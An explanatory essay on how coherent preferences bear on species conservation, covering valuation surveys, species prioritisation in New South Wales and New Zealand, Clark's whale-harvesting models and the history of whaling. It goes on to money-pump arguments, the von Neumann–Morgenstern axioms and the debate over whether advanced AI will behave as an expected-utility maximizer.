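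But the same bias works against restoring nature. A farmer whose grandfather drained a marsh may demand far more for the field than conservationists would pay to get the marsh back. If the valley's residents became coherent, they might settle on $6 million as easily as on $1 million. Researchers have mostly asked what people would pay, even where people already have a right to the thing and it would be more fitting to ask what they would accept to give it up, so the published values tend to be the lower ones.

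### Refusing to set a price

Some people will not name a price. In the bird survey, 17% of the shoppers gave no number, and another 8% wrote zero for reasons that Desvousges and colleagues classed as protests. Not all of them thought birds were beyond price. The protest reasons included thinking that one's household should not have to pay and being unable to work out a dollar amount, which may mean having no ranking of birds against money. The economists left out these answers and a few very large ones, 29% in total.

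Clive Spash and Nick Hanley (1995) looked at refusals more directly in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, and found that a significant proportion of people would not trade biodiversity for any amount of other goods. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If *s* is the number of surviving species and *m* is the person's money, someone with these preferences always chooses the option with the higher *s*, and considers *m* only when *s* is equal.

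That view is extreme but consistent. The person can rank every pair of options without the ranking going in a circle, so a trader can't exploit them through a cycle of swaps. These preferences violate expected utility theory, which requires that a large enough gain in money could make up for a small enough chance of losing a species. But someone who valued each species at a trillion dollars would satisfy the theory and make the same choice in almost any situation they were likely to face.

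An agent that really had such preferences would spend its last dollar to slightly improve a snail species' chance of survival. People who refuse to put a price on species do not live like that. They drive cars and buy furniture like everyone else. They could remove this inconsistency between their words and actions either by acting as they talk, which would help species enormously, or by admitting that they accept some trades, which would give species a price.

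Experiments suggest that many people would choose the second way. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, 2000) studied values that people said they would never trade for anything. Many subjects became willing to trade them once they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely.

The refusal may still be politically useful. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a child's life or on the hospital's other needs. People condemned the administrator who kept the money for the hospital. They also thought less of an administrator who saved the child after long deliberation than of one who decided to do so immediately. Tetlock calls this kind of choice a taboo trade-off, one that people think it is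 wrong even to consider. If voters feel the same way about extinction, a politician who proposes letting a species die to save money takes a risk, whatever the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

American law similarly forbids officials to consider economic costs when they decide whether a species is endangered; they must rely only on the best available science, as the magazine Choices explains. But a listed species does not automatically get the money it needs, so officials still have to decide which ones to pay for.

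### Panthers, owls and beetles

Conservation decisions have favoured large and familiar animals. *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (Metrick and Weitzman, 1996) analysed which species the US government protected and how much it spent on each. It found that "visceral" traits, such as physical size and whether people think of the animal as a "higher form of life", mattered much more than scientific ones, such as how endangered a species was and how few close relatives it had.

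The public has similar tastes. *Public decides worth of endangered species based on looks first* (Hance, 2008) reports that Berta Martin combined 60 studies of what people would pay to save particular species and found that attractiveness mattered most. Donald Coursey, of the University of Chicago, asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 threatened land animals. Bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears ranked highest, and rats, bats and beetles ranked near the bottom. Coursey told High Country News that federal spending followed much the same order, with nearly $5 million spent on each Florida panther.

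A person can coherently prefer panthers to beetles, just as they can prefer apples to quinces. If anything, the match between what Americans say and what their government spends is evidence of consistency. A coherent agent with these preferences would neglect beetles even more thoroughly.

Some of the spending is harder to explain as taste. The northern spotted owl received $26.4 million over three years, although it is a subspecies and its near-twins are in little danger, according to Harvard Magazine (1999). Metrick and Weitzman told readers of an economics journal that such behaviour "may not reflect a reasoned cost-benefit calculation". If so, they wrote, people should fix it, and if not, they should be honest about what they want. In the abstract of that article, Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, blame the "fuzziness of the objective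 function". In other words, nobody has said exactly what all the spending is meant to achieve. (Part of the owl's money may really have been for old forests, since the owl gave conservationists a legal means of protecting them.)

### More species for the same money

Officials in New Zealand and Australia have tried to be precise about which species to protect. *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species* (Joseph, Maloney and Possingham, 2009) describes a method for ranking New Zealand's conservation projects. Planners had usually ranked species by how endangered or valuable they were, and had ignored the cost of saving them and the likelihood of success. By including both, planners could manage substantially more species with the same budget.

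The state of New South Wales adopted a version of the method in 2013. Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, in *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*, describe how officials consulted 262 experts about 368 species and gave each project a score:

score = benefit × likelihood of success ÷ cost

The benefit is how much the project would raise the species' chance of having a viable population in 100 years. Suppose a shrub and a wallaby each have a 5% chance without help and a 95% chance with it, so the benefit is 0.9 for both. The shrub's project costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of working, so it scores 4.5 per million dollars. The wallaby's project costs $10 million and has a 90% chance of working, so it scores about 0.08. Multiplying benefit by likelihood gives the expected number of species saved, so a planner who ranks projects this way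 is close to maximizing expected utility, with every species counting the same.

The 100 best-ranked projects would cost about $483,000 a year, and all 368 would cost about $9.8 million. For roughly $4.9 million a year, the state could pay for either the 300 best-ranked projects or the remaining 68. A government that wants to save as many species as it can fails by its own standard if it starts with the expensive ones because they are popular, so greater coherence clearly helps species in this case.

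It is less certain how much the method has helped in practice. The state planned to carry out complete projects for more than 300 species between 2017 and 2021, whereas it had carried out every priority action for only 49 between 2007 and 2011. But it had also committed $100 million to the programme, so better planning cannot explain all of the increase, and the planned projects might not save the species. Brazill-Boast and colleagues suggest that the method helped to attract the money, which is plausible but hard to prove.

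*Use of surrogate species to cost‐effectively prioritize conservation actions* describes another way to save money, by choosing "umbrella" species whose protection also helps other species that live in the same places and face the same threats. In a planning exercise, the method made management seven times as efficient by avoiding duplicate work.

None of this requires anyone to put a price on a species. *How to Decide Whether to Move Species Threatened by Climate Change* points out that cost-effectiveness analysis avoids the ethical problem of converting species into dollars, because it compares the number of species saved with the money spent. Someone who refuses to trade a frog for money can still prefer saving two frogs to saving one.

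Coherence does make some species worse off. Only three of the 80 projects in the top group in New South Wales were for animals, compared with about nine expected by chance, because plants are often cheaper to save. *The Noah's Ark Problem* (Weitzman, 1998) derives a general formula for such choices, under which the best plan is to protect some species as fully as possible and give others nothing. A government that spreads its money inconsistently may keep a few doomed species alive for longer.

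The formula also allows for favourites. Weitzman's ranking multiplies the improvement in a species' chances of survival per dollar by its value, which includes how distinctive it is and how much people like having it around. A planner who loves pandas can give them a higher value. The New Zealand planners found that the budget would cover 16 of 32 projects if every species counted equally, but only 11 if they gave more weight to species they considered more valuable. Both plans are coherent, and whether the budget covers the five extra projects depends on what the planner cares about.

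The officials in New South Wales do not follow their ranking mechanically. Dropping a long-running project because it scores badly could waste years of data and the goodwill of local volunteers. An appealing animal may also attract donors who would never give money to save a shrub, so spending some of the budget on that animal could make sense even to someone who cared only about the number of species.

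All these plans begin with a fixed conservation budget, so they offer little evidence on whether more coherent people would set aside as much. The dolphin example suggests they might set aside less, since people chose medical care for farm workers over dolphins. But most of what people buy is less noble than medical care. Kahneman and Ritov mention an experiment by Julie Irwin and colleagues (1993) in which the alternative was a better video recorder. People offered more money for the video recorder than for cleaner air, but often chose the air when they had to pick one.

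## What would a coherent resource maximizer do with a species?

The New South Wales planners began with money the state had already set aside for threatened species. An owner who wants only profit has no such budget, and may not look after even a valuable population the way a farmer looks after a herd. The mathematician Colin Clark (1973) argued in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, and in a companion article in *Science*, that competition only partly explained overhunting. Economists had mostly blamed competition, because hunters who share a population have little reason to leave animals for one another. In the *Science* article, Clark wrote that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007).

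Clark's owner is a resource maximizer with perfectly coherent preferences, so the model separates coherence from concern for other species.

### Whales as an investment

Suppose someone owns all the whales in an ocean. If *x* is the number of whales, then without hunting the population grows each year by

F(x) = r x (1 − x/K)

Here *K* is the number of whales the ocean can support and *r* is the growth rate when whales are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that *K* is 400,000 and *r* is 5% a year. A population of 1,000 then adds about 50 whales a year. A population of 200,000 adds 5,000, the maximum, and one of 400,000 adds none because food is so short that deaths equal births.

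The owner discounts future income at a rate δ. At a rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today. Even a patient owner will discount at this rate if other investments earn 10%. Discounting is coherent as long as the owner applies the same rate every year.

Suppose also that hunting is free and that every carcass sells for $10,000. An owner who leaves one more whale alive gets F′(x) more whales a year, where F′(x) is the extra growth from one extra whale. An owner who kills the whale and invests the money earns δ. It therefore pays to go on killing until the two returns are equal:

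F′(x) = δ

Since F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), the best number to keep is

x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

At δ = 3%, this comes to 80,000 whales. An owner who starts with a full ocean kills 320,000 at once and then 3,200 a year forever. The 80,000 survivors bring in $32 million a year. Killing them would raise $800 million, which would earn only $24 million a year at 3%.

At δ = 10%, the formula gives a negative number, so the owner keeps none. Even in a nearly empty ocean, a $10,000 whale adds at most $500 worth of growth a year, while $10,000 in the bank earns $1,000. Killing all 400,000 raises $4 billion, which earns $400 million a year in interest. An owner who kept 200,000, the population size that grows fastest, would get only $250 million a year, including interest on the money from selling the other half.

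Selling 400,000 whales at once would ruin the price. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, account for this by assuming that the benefit from hunting rises less than proportionally with the number killed. They found that an owner whose discount rate exceeds the species' growth rate would still exterminate a small population, but not a large one.

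### When the last animals are hard to find

Hunting also costs money, and it usually costs more per animal as animals become scarce. If killing one whale costs c(x) when there are *x* whales, and *p* is the price of a carcass, the condition becomes

F′(x) − c′(x)F(x) / (p − c(x)) = δ

*The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks* (Clark, Clarke and Munro, 1979) calls this a "modified golden rule". The new term is positive because c(x) falls as whales become more common. It represents a second reason to leave a whale alive, since a larger population makes every later hunt cheaper.

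Suppose a whale carcass sells for $10,000, and killing a whale costs $5,000 when there are 40,000 whales and $10,000 when there are 20,000. The owner with a 10% discount rate, who would have killed every whale if hunting were free, now stops when about 35,000 are left. No discount rate, however high, would make the owner go below 20,000, because every further kill would lose money.

This protection depends on costs rising far enough. If even the last whale would sell at a profit, a high enough discount rate leads to extermination. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes Clark's result that an owner exterminates a population whenever the discount rate δ is more than twice the population's maximum growth rate. For the whales in the example, that means any rate above 10%.

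Economists have argued ever since about whether the danger is real. Sinn (1982) found that even a very slow-growing species should survive if hunting costs depend on population size. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, studied four fisheries, including one for orange roughy, a long-lived, slow-growing fish. In all four, the most profitable population was larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch. According to the University of Washington, crews fishing these larger populations would need 20–30% less effort for the same or a slightly smaller catch, and fishing would start losing money long before the fish ran out.

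Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that fears of extinction under private ownership were "not baseless". Evidence from four fisheries cannot settle the question for every species, because some fish gather in dense schools that are cheap to catch even when few schools remain.

Even steeply rising costs may not save a species that needs a minimum number of animals to survive. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that an owner may choose to drive such a species extinct at any discount rate, however low, if the population starts just above the minimum and hunting is still profitable somewhat below it. Such a population grows so slowly at first that the owner would wait a very long time for any substantial profit. A patient owner might therefore keep a healthy population but finish off one that earlier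 hunters had nearly destroyed.

Greater capability can make things worse for the animals, because better technology makes the last ones cheaper to find and may also raise the return on other investments, which raises δ.

### Land that could earn more

The ocean has few other uses that compete with whales, but farmers may want the land a forest animal lives on. In *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (1994), the economist Timothy Swanson treats species as assets that compete with other assets for a place in a country's portfolio. When a species is worth little or grows slowly, people convert it, or the land it lives on, into something that pays better.

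Suppose an estate has room for 400 large grazing animals, with the same 5% growth rate and $10,000 price as the whales. An owner who discounts at 3% keeps a herd of 80 and earns $32,000 a year from hunting. Killing and selling all 80 would earn $24,000 a year in interest, so keeping the herd earns $8,000 a year more. If a rancher offers more than $8,000 a year for the land, the owner kills the herd and accepts. If the estate covers 200 square kilometres, the owner would do the same for any use that pays more than $40 per square kilometre a year.

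Scarcity does not protect a species from habitat clearance, because a farmer can plough a meadow without finding the last beetle in it. The beetle may have no price, and then a resource maximizer will clear the meadow for any profit, however small.

A high price can therefore help an animal on land, although it endangers a whale that anyone may hunt. If the price of the grazing animals doubled, the herd's margin would double to $16,000 a year. A ban on selling them would remove it. Swanson writes that models of overhunting have been the basis for most policies against extinction, and such policies often try to make hunting less profitable. That makes sense when poachers are the threat, but it can backfire when the owner is choosing between wildlife and cattle. (If nobody guards the herd, a higher price mostly attracts more poachers.)

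### An owner who likes whales

Now suppose the owner of the ocean has a conservation value and would pay *a* dollars a year for each living whale, apart from any profit. The surveys in the previous section were attempts to measure amounts like this. If hunting is free again, a living whale now provides both growth and satisfaction, so the condition is

F′(x) + a/p = δ

and the best number to keep is

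x* = (K/2)(1 − (δ − a/p)/r)

or zero if that is negative. With carcasses still at $10,000, the results are:

| Discount rate | Value of each living whale per year | a/p | Whales kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0 | 0% | 80,000 |
| 3% | $100 | 1% | 120,000 |
| 10% | $0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | $400 | 4% | 0 |
| 10% | $800 | 8% | 120,000 |
| 10% | $1,500 | 15% | 400,000 |

All six owners are equally coherent, but one never kills a whale, two exterminate them and the other three fall in between. Coherence therefore does not determine what happens to the whales. That depends on how much the owner values living whales, what a carcass is worth and what else the owner could do with the money. The fourth premise of the argument from incoherence, that a coherent agent would leave no room for restraint, is true of only some of these owners.

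However, the owner who values each whale at $400 a year kills every one, despite sincerely caring about whales and standing to get $160 million worth of satisfaction a year from a full ocean. A living whale offers $400 of satisfaction and at most $500 of growth a year, while the money from its carcass earns $1,000. The owner still values whales after the last one is dead, but this has not saved any of them. In this model, any value below $500 per whale per year has the same result at a 10% discount rate.

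A less coherent owner with the same feelings might have left some whales alive because it never finished the calculation. This is the best case for the idea that slack protects other species, and it applies to agents that care a little. But slack could also hurt whales if the owner who values them at $1,500 forgot to stop the hunters.

The finding that a small value saves no whales depends partly on the assumption that the owner values every whale equally. Someone who wants whales to go on existing may care far more about the first thousand than about the next hundred thousand. For an owner who can earn 10% interest, keeping 1,000 whales would mean losing about $1 million a year in interest, but selling the 50 whales added by breeding each year would bring in about $500,000. The owner would keep the 1,000 if the species' survival were worth more to them than the remaining $500,000 a year,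 provided that 1,000 are enough for a healthy population. That is about a three-hundredth of the $160 million that was too little to save any whales when it was spread evenly over all of them.

Wealth can also lift a small value over the threshold. If the logarithmic agent from the first section, which will pay more for a species as it grows richer, starts at $400 per whale, it will pass $500 once its fortune has grown by a quarter. (Whether AI agents would keep small values of this kind at all is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

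### Whaling without an owner

Clark's own example was the blue whale, which whalers nearly exterminated. Norwegian whalers introduced factory ships in the 1926 season, and the industry then expanded greatly, according to *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling* (Clark and Lamberson, 1982). Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* (1970) reported that whalers killed almost 30,000 blue whales in the peak season of 1930–31. By 1970, five years after the hunt became illegal, estimates of how many were left ranged from 600 to 3,000.

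Clark's model describes a single owner, but nobody owned the blue whales. A captain who spared one was leaving it for a rival, so even a captain with a very low discount rate had no reason to wait. Economists call this open access. In the earlier example with rising costs, competing crews would keep hunting until 20,000 whales remained and killing another would bring no profit. A single owner would stop at about 35,000 with a 10% discount rate and at about 112,000 with a 3% rate. Competition is worse for the whalers too. Each crew can be coherent while the industry as a whole destroys its own income, much as the voters deciding about the forest each had consistent preferences that added up to a cycle.

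Bowhead whales in the Arctic also suffered from open access. *Bioeconomics and the Bowhead Whale* estimates that one population fell from between 11,000 and 18,000 in 1848 to between 1,000 and 3,500 adults in 1914. Dutch whalers had hunted another population farther east. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay found that, under assumptions common in fisheries models, a regulator who cared only about the industry's profits could have saved that population. Such a regulator would also have raised the whalers' incomes. In that case, a single coherent profit maximizer might have done better for the whales than the competing companies did.

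Johnston (2005), in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use*, argues that open access generally does not end in extinction, and in the example above rising costs stop the hunt. Rising costs protected blue whales less than a one-species model would suggest, because whalers could also make money from other species. Off northern Norway, where Sven Foyn began hunting with a new system in 1864, the catch was at first mainly blue whales but had shifted to fin whales by 1882, according to a history from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. It costs a crew already at sea for fin whales little extra to kill a blue whale it happens to meet, however rare blue whales have become.

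The resale value of the ships also matters. Clark, Clarke and Munro showed that once an owner has bought a fleet it can't resell, only the running costs count, so it is profitable to hunt the population down further than if the ships could be sold. Factory ships had few other uses, which gave even a well-run company a reason to keep hunting too long.

The growth curve in the model is also wrong for whales. *Density dependence only affects increase rates in baleen whale populations* (Kanaji, Williams and colleagues, 2024) found that the growth of recovering populations slows only when whales are abundant. In a curve that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) has used, a population adds the most whales per year at about 60% of its full size, rather than at half as in the simple model. With that curve, the owner with a 3% discount rate keeps about 164,000 whales, twice as many as with the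 simple model. The owner with a 10% rate still kills them all if hunting is free, because a scarce population grows at only 5%.

The end of most whaling is harder to explain by profit alone. The IWC had banned killing most baleen whale species by 1980, and a general moratorium on commercial whaling followed in 1986. Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, credit economics more than the moratorium for ending most whaling. Conrad and Bjørndal (1993), in *On the Resumption of Commercial Whaling*, list scientific evidence of depletion among the reasons for the moratorium, but think the whale's power as a symbol for environmentalists may have mattered most.

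These explanations are compatible because the outcome in the model depends on *a* divided by *p*. The owner who valued each whale at $400 a year exterminated them when a carcass sold for $10,000. If cheaper oils cut the price to $5,000, *a*/*p* doubles to 8% and the same owner keeps 120,000 whales without caring about them any more than before. Something like this may have happened to the sei whale, since governments banned the hunt when there was little money left in it.

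By then, profit alone might have spared most members of some species. Conrad and Bjørndal calculated the most profitable population of minke whales in the northeast Atlantic, where there would be about 82,000 adults without hunting. For a fleet of average productivity, it ranged from 57,770, with 1,675 kills a year, to 81,052, with 137. They left out any value that people place on living whales, so their results show that high costs and modest prices can be enough to protect most of a population.

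Adding such a value could end the hunt altogether if the people who hold it could pay the whalers to stop. *Bioeconomic Models and Sustainable Use of Marine Resources* examines a market in which whalers and conservationists trade shares of the permitted catch, and finds that the conservationists would most likely buy the whalers out. Nobody could have made such a purchase in 1930, because a crew paid to spare a whale could not stop the next ship from killing it.

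## What do money-pump arguments prove?

All six whale owners in the last section's table ranked their options consistently, including the two who killed every whale. Philosophers use money-pump arguments to show that a rational agent must have consistent preferences, because an agent with inconsistent ones will pay for things it could have had for nothing. Some AI safety researchers have used the same arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave.

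Suppose a landowner has circular preferences, like the fruit shopper in the first section. The owner prefers logging a forest to keeping it, farming the land to logging it, and keeping the forest to farming the land. The owner holds a contract to keep the forest next year. A broker charges $100 for each of three swaps, first to a logging contract, then to a farming contract, and then back to the original. The owner now has the same contract as before and $300 less. No trees have been cut, because the contracts haven't started yet, and the broker can repeat the swaps.

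The owner has to give up one of the three preferences to be safe from the broker, but the argument doesn't establish which one. An owner who comes to prefer keeping the forest to logging it will rank keeping first, farming second and logging last. If the owner instead comes to prefer logging to farming, logging ranks first, and if the owner comes to prefer farming to keeping, farming ranks first. Any of these changes would make the owner's preferences coherent, but only the first would preserve the forest.

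### An owner who looks ahead

An owner who knew about all three offers in advance would not accept them all. At the third offer, this owner would pay to swap the farm for the forest, so accepting the second offer would lead back to the forest with $300 gone. The owner would rather log the forest and lose only $100, and so accepts the first offer and refuses the second. The broker has not exploited this owner, who prefers logging the forest to keeping it, but the forest is logged because the owner looked ahead.

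In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes the strongest case for these arguments, with pumps that work even on agents who look ahead. In one of them, a broker first asks a forest's owner for $100 to go away. If the owner refuses, the broker will offer a farming contract in exchange for the forest, and if the owner refuses that too, a logging contract. The owner knows they would accept the logging contract if they reached the last offer. Because they prefer farming to logging, they would accept the farming contract before then. But they would rather pay $100 and keep the forest than farm, so they pay. They could have kept the forest for free by refusing three times, but given their preferences at the later offers, they would not have kept refusing. In a longer version, the owner pays over a million dollars.

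Gustafsson rejects six versions of the reply that an owner could resolve to refuse every offer. When the last offer comes, the owner still prefers logging to keeping the forest, so refusing means acting against their own preference. If they refuse because they have come to prefer the forest, their preferences no longer run in a circle, and the reply no longer defends circular preferences.

### The four axioms

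Circular preferences are only one way of being incoherent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximizes expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Write X ≻ Y if the agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y if it either prefers X or is indifferent. Write pX + (1−p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p is more than 0 and less than 1. The axioms are:

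- **Completeness:** for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both).
- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence:** if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and p.
- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between X and Z is worse than Y.

The theorem does not mention brokers or losses. Money-pump arguments are supposed to supply the reason for obeying the axioms, so each axiom needs a pump of its own:

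| Axiom | An owner who breaks it | How the broker profits |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | cannot rank a forest against a mine | the owner pays to avoid their own later choices |
| Transitivity | is indifferent between felling no trees and ten, and between ten and twenty, but prefers none to twenty | small fees break the ties and turn the preferences into a circle |
| Independence | prefers one option to another, but reverses this when both become equally risky | the owner pays the broker to withdraw a later offer |
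| Continuity | will not accept any risk, however small, of losing a species | the owner pays a fixed sum for a vanishingly small reduction in risk |

The pump for independence is the hardest to see. Suppose the owner prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Many people would choose this way, because in the second case either option might leave them with nothing.

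Suppose this owner has a prospecting licence. A survey has a two-in-three chance of finding ore, and any ore found has an even chance of being worth $3 million, so the overall chance of $3 million is one in three. The broker promises that if the survey finds ore, the owner may swap the licence for $1 million in cash. The owner knows they would accept, so the offer turns the licence into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which today they like less than the original gamble. They therefore pay the broker to withdraw the offer, though they could have kept the licence for free by turning down the cash.

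The case for continuity is weaker. Some of the survey respondents discussed earlier said they would not trade biodiversity for any amount of money. If they meant it, they would pay a dollar to remove even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. Gustafsson finds this hard to defend, but calls the argument only "almost a money-pump argument", because the payer does get something for the dollar. A landowner who won't trade a species for any amount of money may spend strangely, but this alone doesn't let a broker guarantee a profit from them.

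### From rational people to AI

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires of an agent. Omohundro, and later Yudkowsky, used similar arguments to predict what powerful AI will be like. Yudkowsky thinks that many theorems about probability and choice describe the same structure in different ways. He argues that we can view an agent as having probabilities and a utility function if it isn't visibly defeating its own purposes. A very capable AI would not keep returning to where it started or needlessly give up things it wants, so we should expect it to look like an expected-utility maximizer, at least to us.

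In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) sets out a simple version of this argument and finds a fault in each of its two premises. The first premise is that violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, but an agent can violate continuity without being exploitable. The second premise is that advanced AI will not be exploitable. Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, but doubts that immunity to money pumps is worth what it would take to achieve.

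The benefit is small unless someone runs the pump. To do so, they must know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the things the AI wants. Anyone with that much power has easier methods, such as lying or making threats, and those work on coherent agents too. Companies function with boards that decide by majority vote, even though such votes can go in circles, as the vote over the forest did in an earlier section.

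Immunity also has drawbacks. It takes effort that engineers could instead put into making an AI better at finance, for example, which would protect it from more of the people who want its money. Computing the best action by expected utility is intractable if the agent describes the world in much detail. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a coherent successor. Suppose the landowner above hands the estate to an heir with the same preferences, except for preferring to keep the forest rather than log it. The heir may pay to stop the logging, which the old owner would regard as paying to make things worse.

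Bales concludes that worries about exploitation will probably push AI closer to maximizing expected utility without taking it all the way. The push should be stronger in situations the AI often meets, and strongest where exploitation is a serious risk. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. (Grace has a separate argument for such a pressure, which the next section takes up.)

### A utility function for any behaviour

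The third premise is that we would learn something useful from knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued against this idea in 2018. A utility function can assign 1 to the history in which the landowner who paid $300 to go round the circle buys exactly those contracts in that order, and 0 to every other history. Under that function, the landowner has maximized utility. We can construct similar functions for a robot that only twitches and for an AI that never touches a tree. We therefore can't predict from coherence alone that an AI will seek resources.

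One critic replied that this argument makes utility trivial only because it treats whole histories as outcomes. On the critic's view, if we first specify what counts as a resource, and consider what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it did, then the claim that it is coherent could turn out false, even for a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agreed, but he was arguing against attempts to predict danger from an AI's intelligence alone, with no assumptions about its goals. He thinks there are plausible arguments that AI will pursue goals dangerously, but that they need assumptions beyond the AI's intelligence.

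Gustafsson blocks the trick by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. Nobody has a sensible reason to want to buy three contracts in a particular order. But this restriction still allows many preferences about the past. A landowner may want a forest that nobody has ever logged and see a replanted one as a poor substitute.

To predict anything, then, we need to know roughly which utility functions AIs are likely to have. Bales suggests studying current training methods for clues, or arguing that AIs will tend to have simple goals. Bales adds that once we know the goals, we may learn little more from the mathematics of expected utility.

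People still disagree about how much the theory can predict. In *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, an online exchange from October 2025, one side defends applying it to AI because it has sometimes predicted the economy when nothing else could, though at other times it was badly wrong. The other side invites anyone impressed by that record to try using the theory to predict the psychology of AIs. By May 2026 the debate had partly moved on to which kinds of agent are easier to train and which kinds companies would want to use. A chess program can play far better than any human while considering only legal moves, and it doesn't need to seize outside resources, such as its opponent's electricity, to win.

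### A forest and two mines

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, made a more basic objection in 2023. Writers on AI had often said that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent will do worse by its own standards unless it maximizes expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not address whether an agent does worse. Other results show that an agent can lose money if its beliefs break the laws of probability, but they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem does show that agents who avoid certain losing policies act as if they maximize expected utility, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

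Shah thought this was partly a disagreement about wording, since every theorem has assumptions and people leave some out when they state it in English. But he agreed that completeness was open to question, and the rest of the dispute is mostly about that axiom.

An agent with incomplete preferences has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between some pair of options. It does not prefer either one, but it isn't indifferent between them. We can tell the two attitudes apart by adding a dollar to one option. An owner who is indifferent between a forest and a mine will choose the mine if its profits rise by a dollar. An owner with a preferential gap may still have no preference after an extra dollar, or even an extra million, so the forest is much safer with that owner.

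Suppose an AI manages a valley that could hold a forest, a mine, or a slightly worse mine that is identical except for a $1 million cleaning bill. The AI prefers the mine to the worse mine, but it has a gap between the forest and each of them. It starts with a permit for the mine, and someone offers to swap this for the forest, then later offers to swap the forest for the worse mine. The AI has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both. It would then have the worse mine when it could have kept the better one.

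Thornley's solution is for the AI never to take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the mine for the forest, it must refuse the worse mine. Refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards, because it never preferred the worse mine to the forest. It can still keep the mine at the first offer, or trade it for the forest and then keep the forest.

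Thornley proved that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. If it doesn't know which offers are coming, a bad result may be due to its ignorance, and a coherent agent could get the same result.

Gustafsson has a pump for exactly this kind of agent. Suppose the AI starts with the forest and will get four offers in turn:

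1. Pay $1 and keep the forest.
2. Pay $2 and keep the forest.
3. Swap the forest for the mine.
4. Swap the forest for the mine and pay $1.

Accepting any offer ends the game, and refusing all four leaves the AI with the forest for free. At the fourth offer, the AI might choose either option, since it can't rank them. At the third, it can take the mine without a fee. Waiting might leave it with the mine and a fee, and can't lead to anything it likes better, so a cautious AI takes the mine. The second offer is therefore a choice between the forest less $2 and the mine, and the AI might again choose either. At the first offer, waiting might mean paying $2 instead of $1 and again can't lead to anything the AI prefers, so it pays the dollar.

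Thornley's rule blocks this scheme. An AI that has turned down the free mine at the third offer will not take the mine with a fee at the fourth, so it can safely wait and keep the forest. Gustafsson recognizes that a similar rule would block the argument if rationality required agents to follow it, but denies that rationality requires this. The free mine is gone by the fourth offer, and letting it influence the choice looks like worrying about money already spent.

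He may be right about rationality, but for predicting AI it is enough that an agent could follow the rule, and nothing in his argument shows that it couldn't. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness also works when the aim is to predict behaviour, but does not develop the point.

### Does the gap last?

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in an online discussion that whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would object at the step that mattered. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which no one can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future and doesn't lose by its own standards, even though it doesn't maximize expected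 utility, and he wanted to see what it would do.

Another participant described such an agent trading in fruit, and the same reasoning applies to the valley. Suppose an AI prefers one outcome to another only if it has at least as much forest and at least as much ore, and more of one of them. If it invents a way to extract ore without felling trees, it will use it, and it will plant trees on bare ground where there is nothing to mine. It could be extremely good at both. But if it can get more ore only by felling trees, it has no preference, and its decision may depend on habit or a random number. This answers Yudkowsky's challenge logically, but it does not show that anyone's training methods would produce such an agent.

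Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the idea into a set of theorems. Petersen adapted a choice rule from Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. Under Petersen's version, an agent discards any available plan that is worse than another. It may pick any of the rest, except that it avoids plans that are worse than something available earlier. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extended the result to cases where chance affects the outcome.

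Each time the AI turns something down, the rule excludes more options for later. Petersen argues that this does not eventually make the AI act exactly like an agent with complete preferences if it knows what choices lie ahead, and proves limits on how far the effect can go when new choices take it by surprise. One limit applies when the AI can rank all forests against each other and all mines against each other, but no forest against any mine. In that case, its choice between the best forest and the best mine stays open however many offers it meets.

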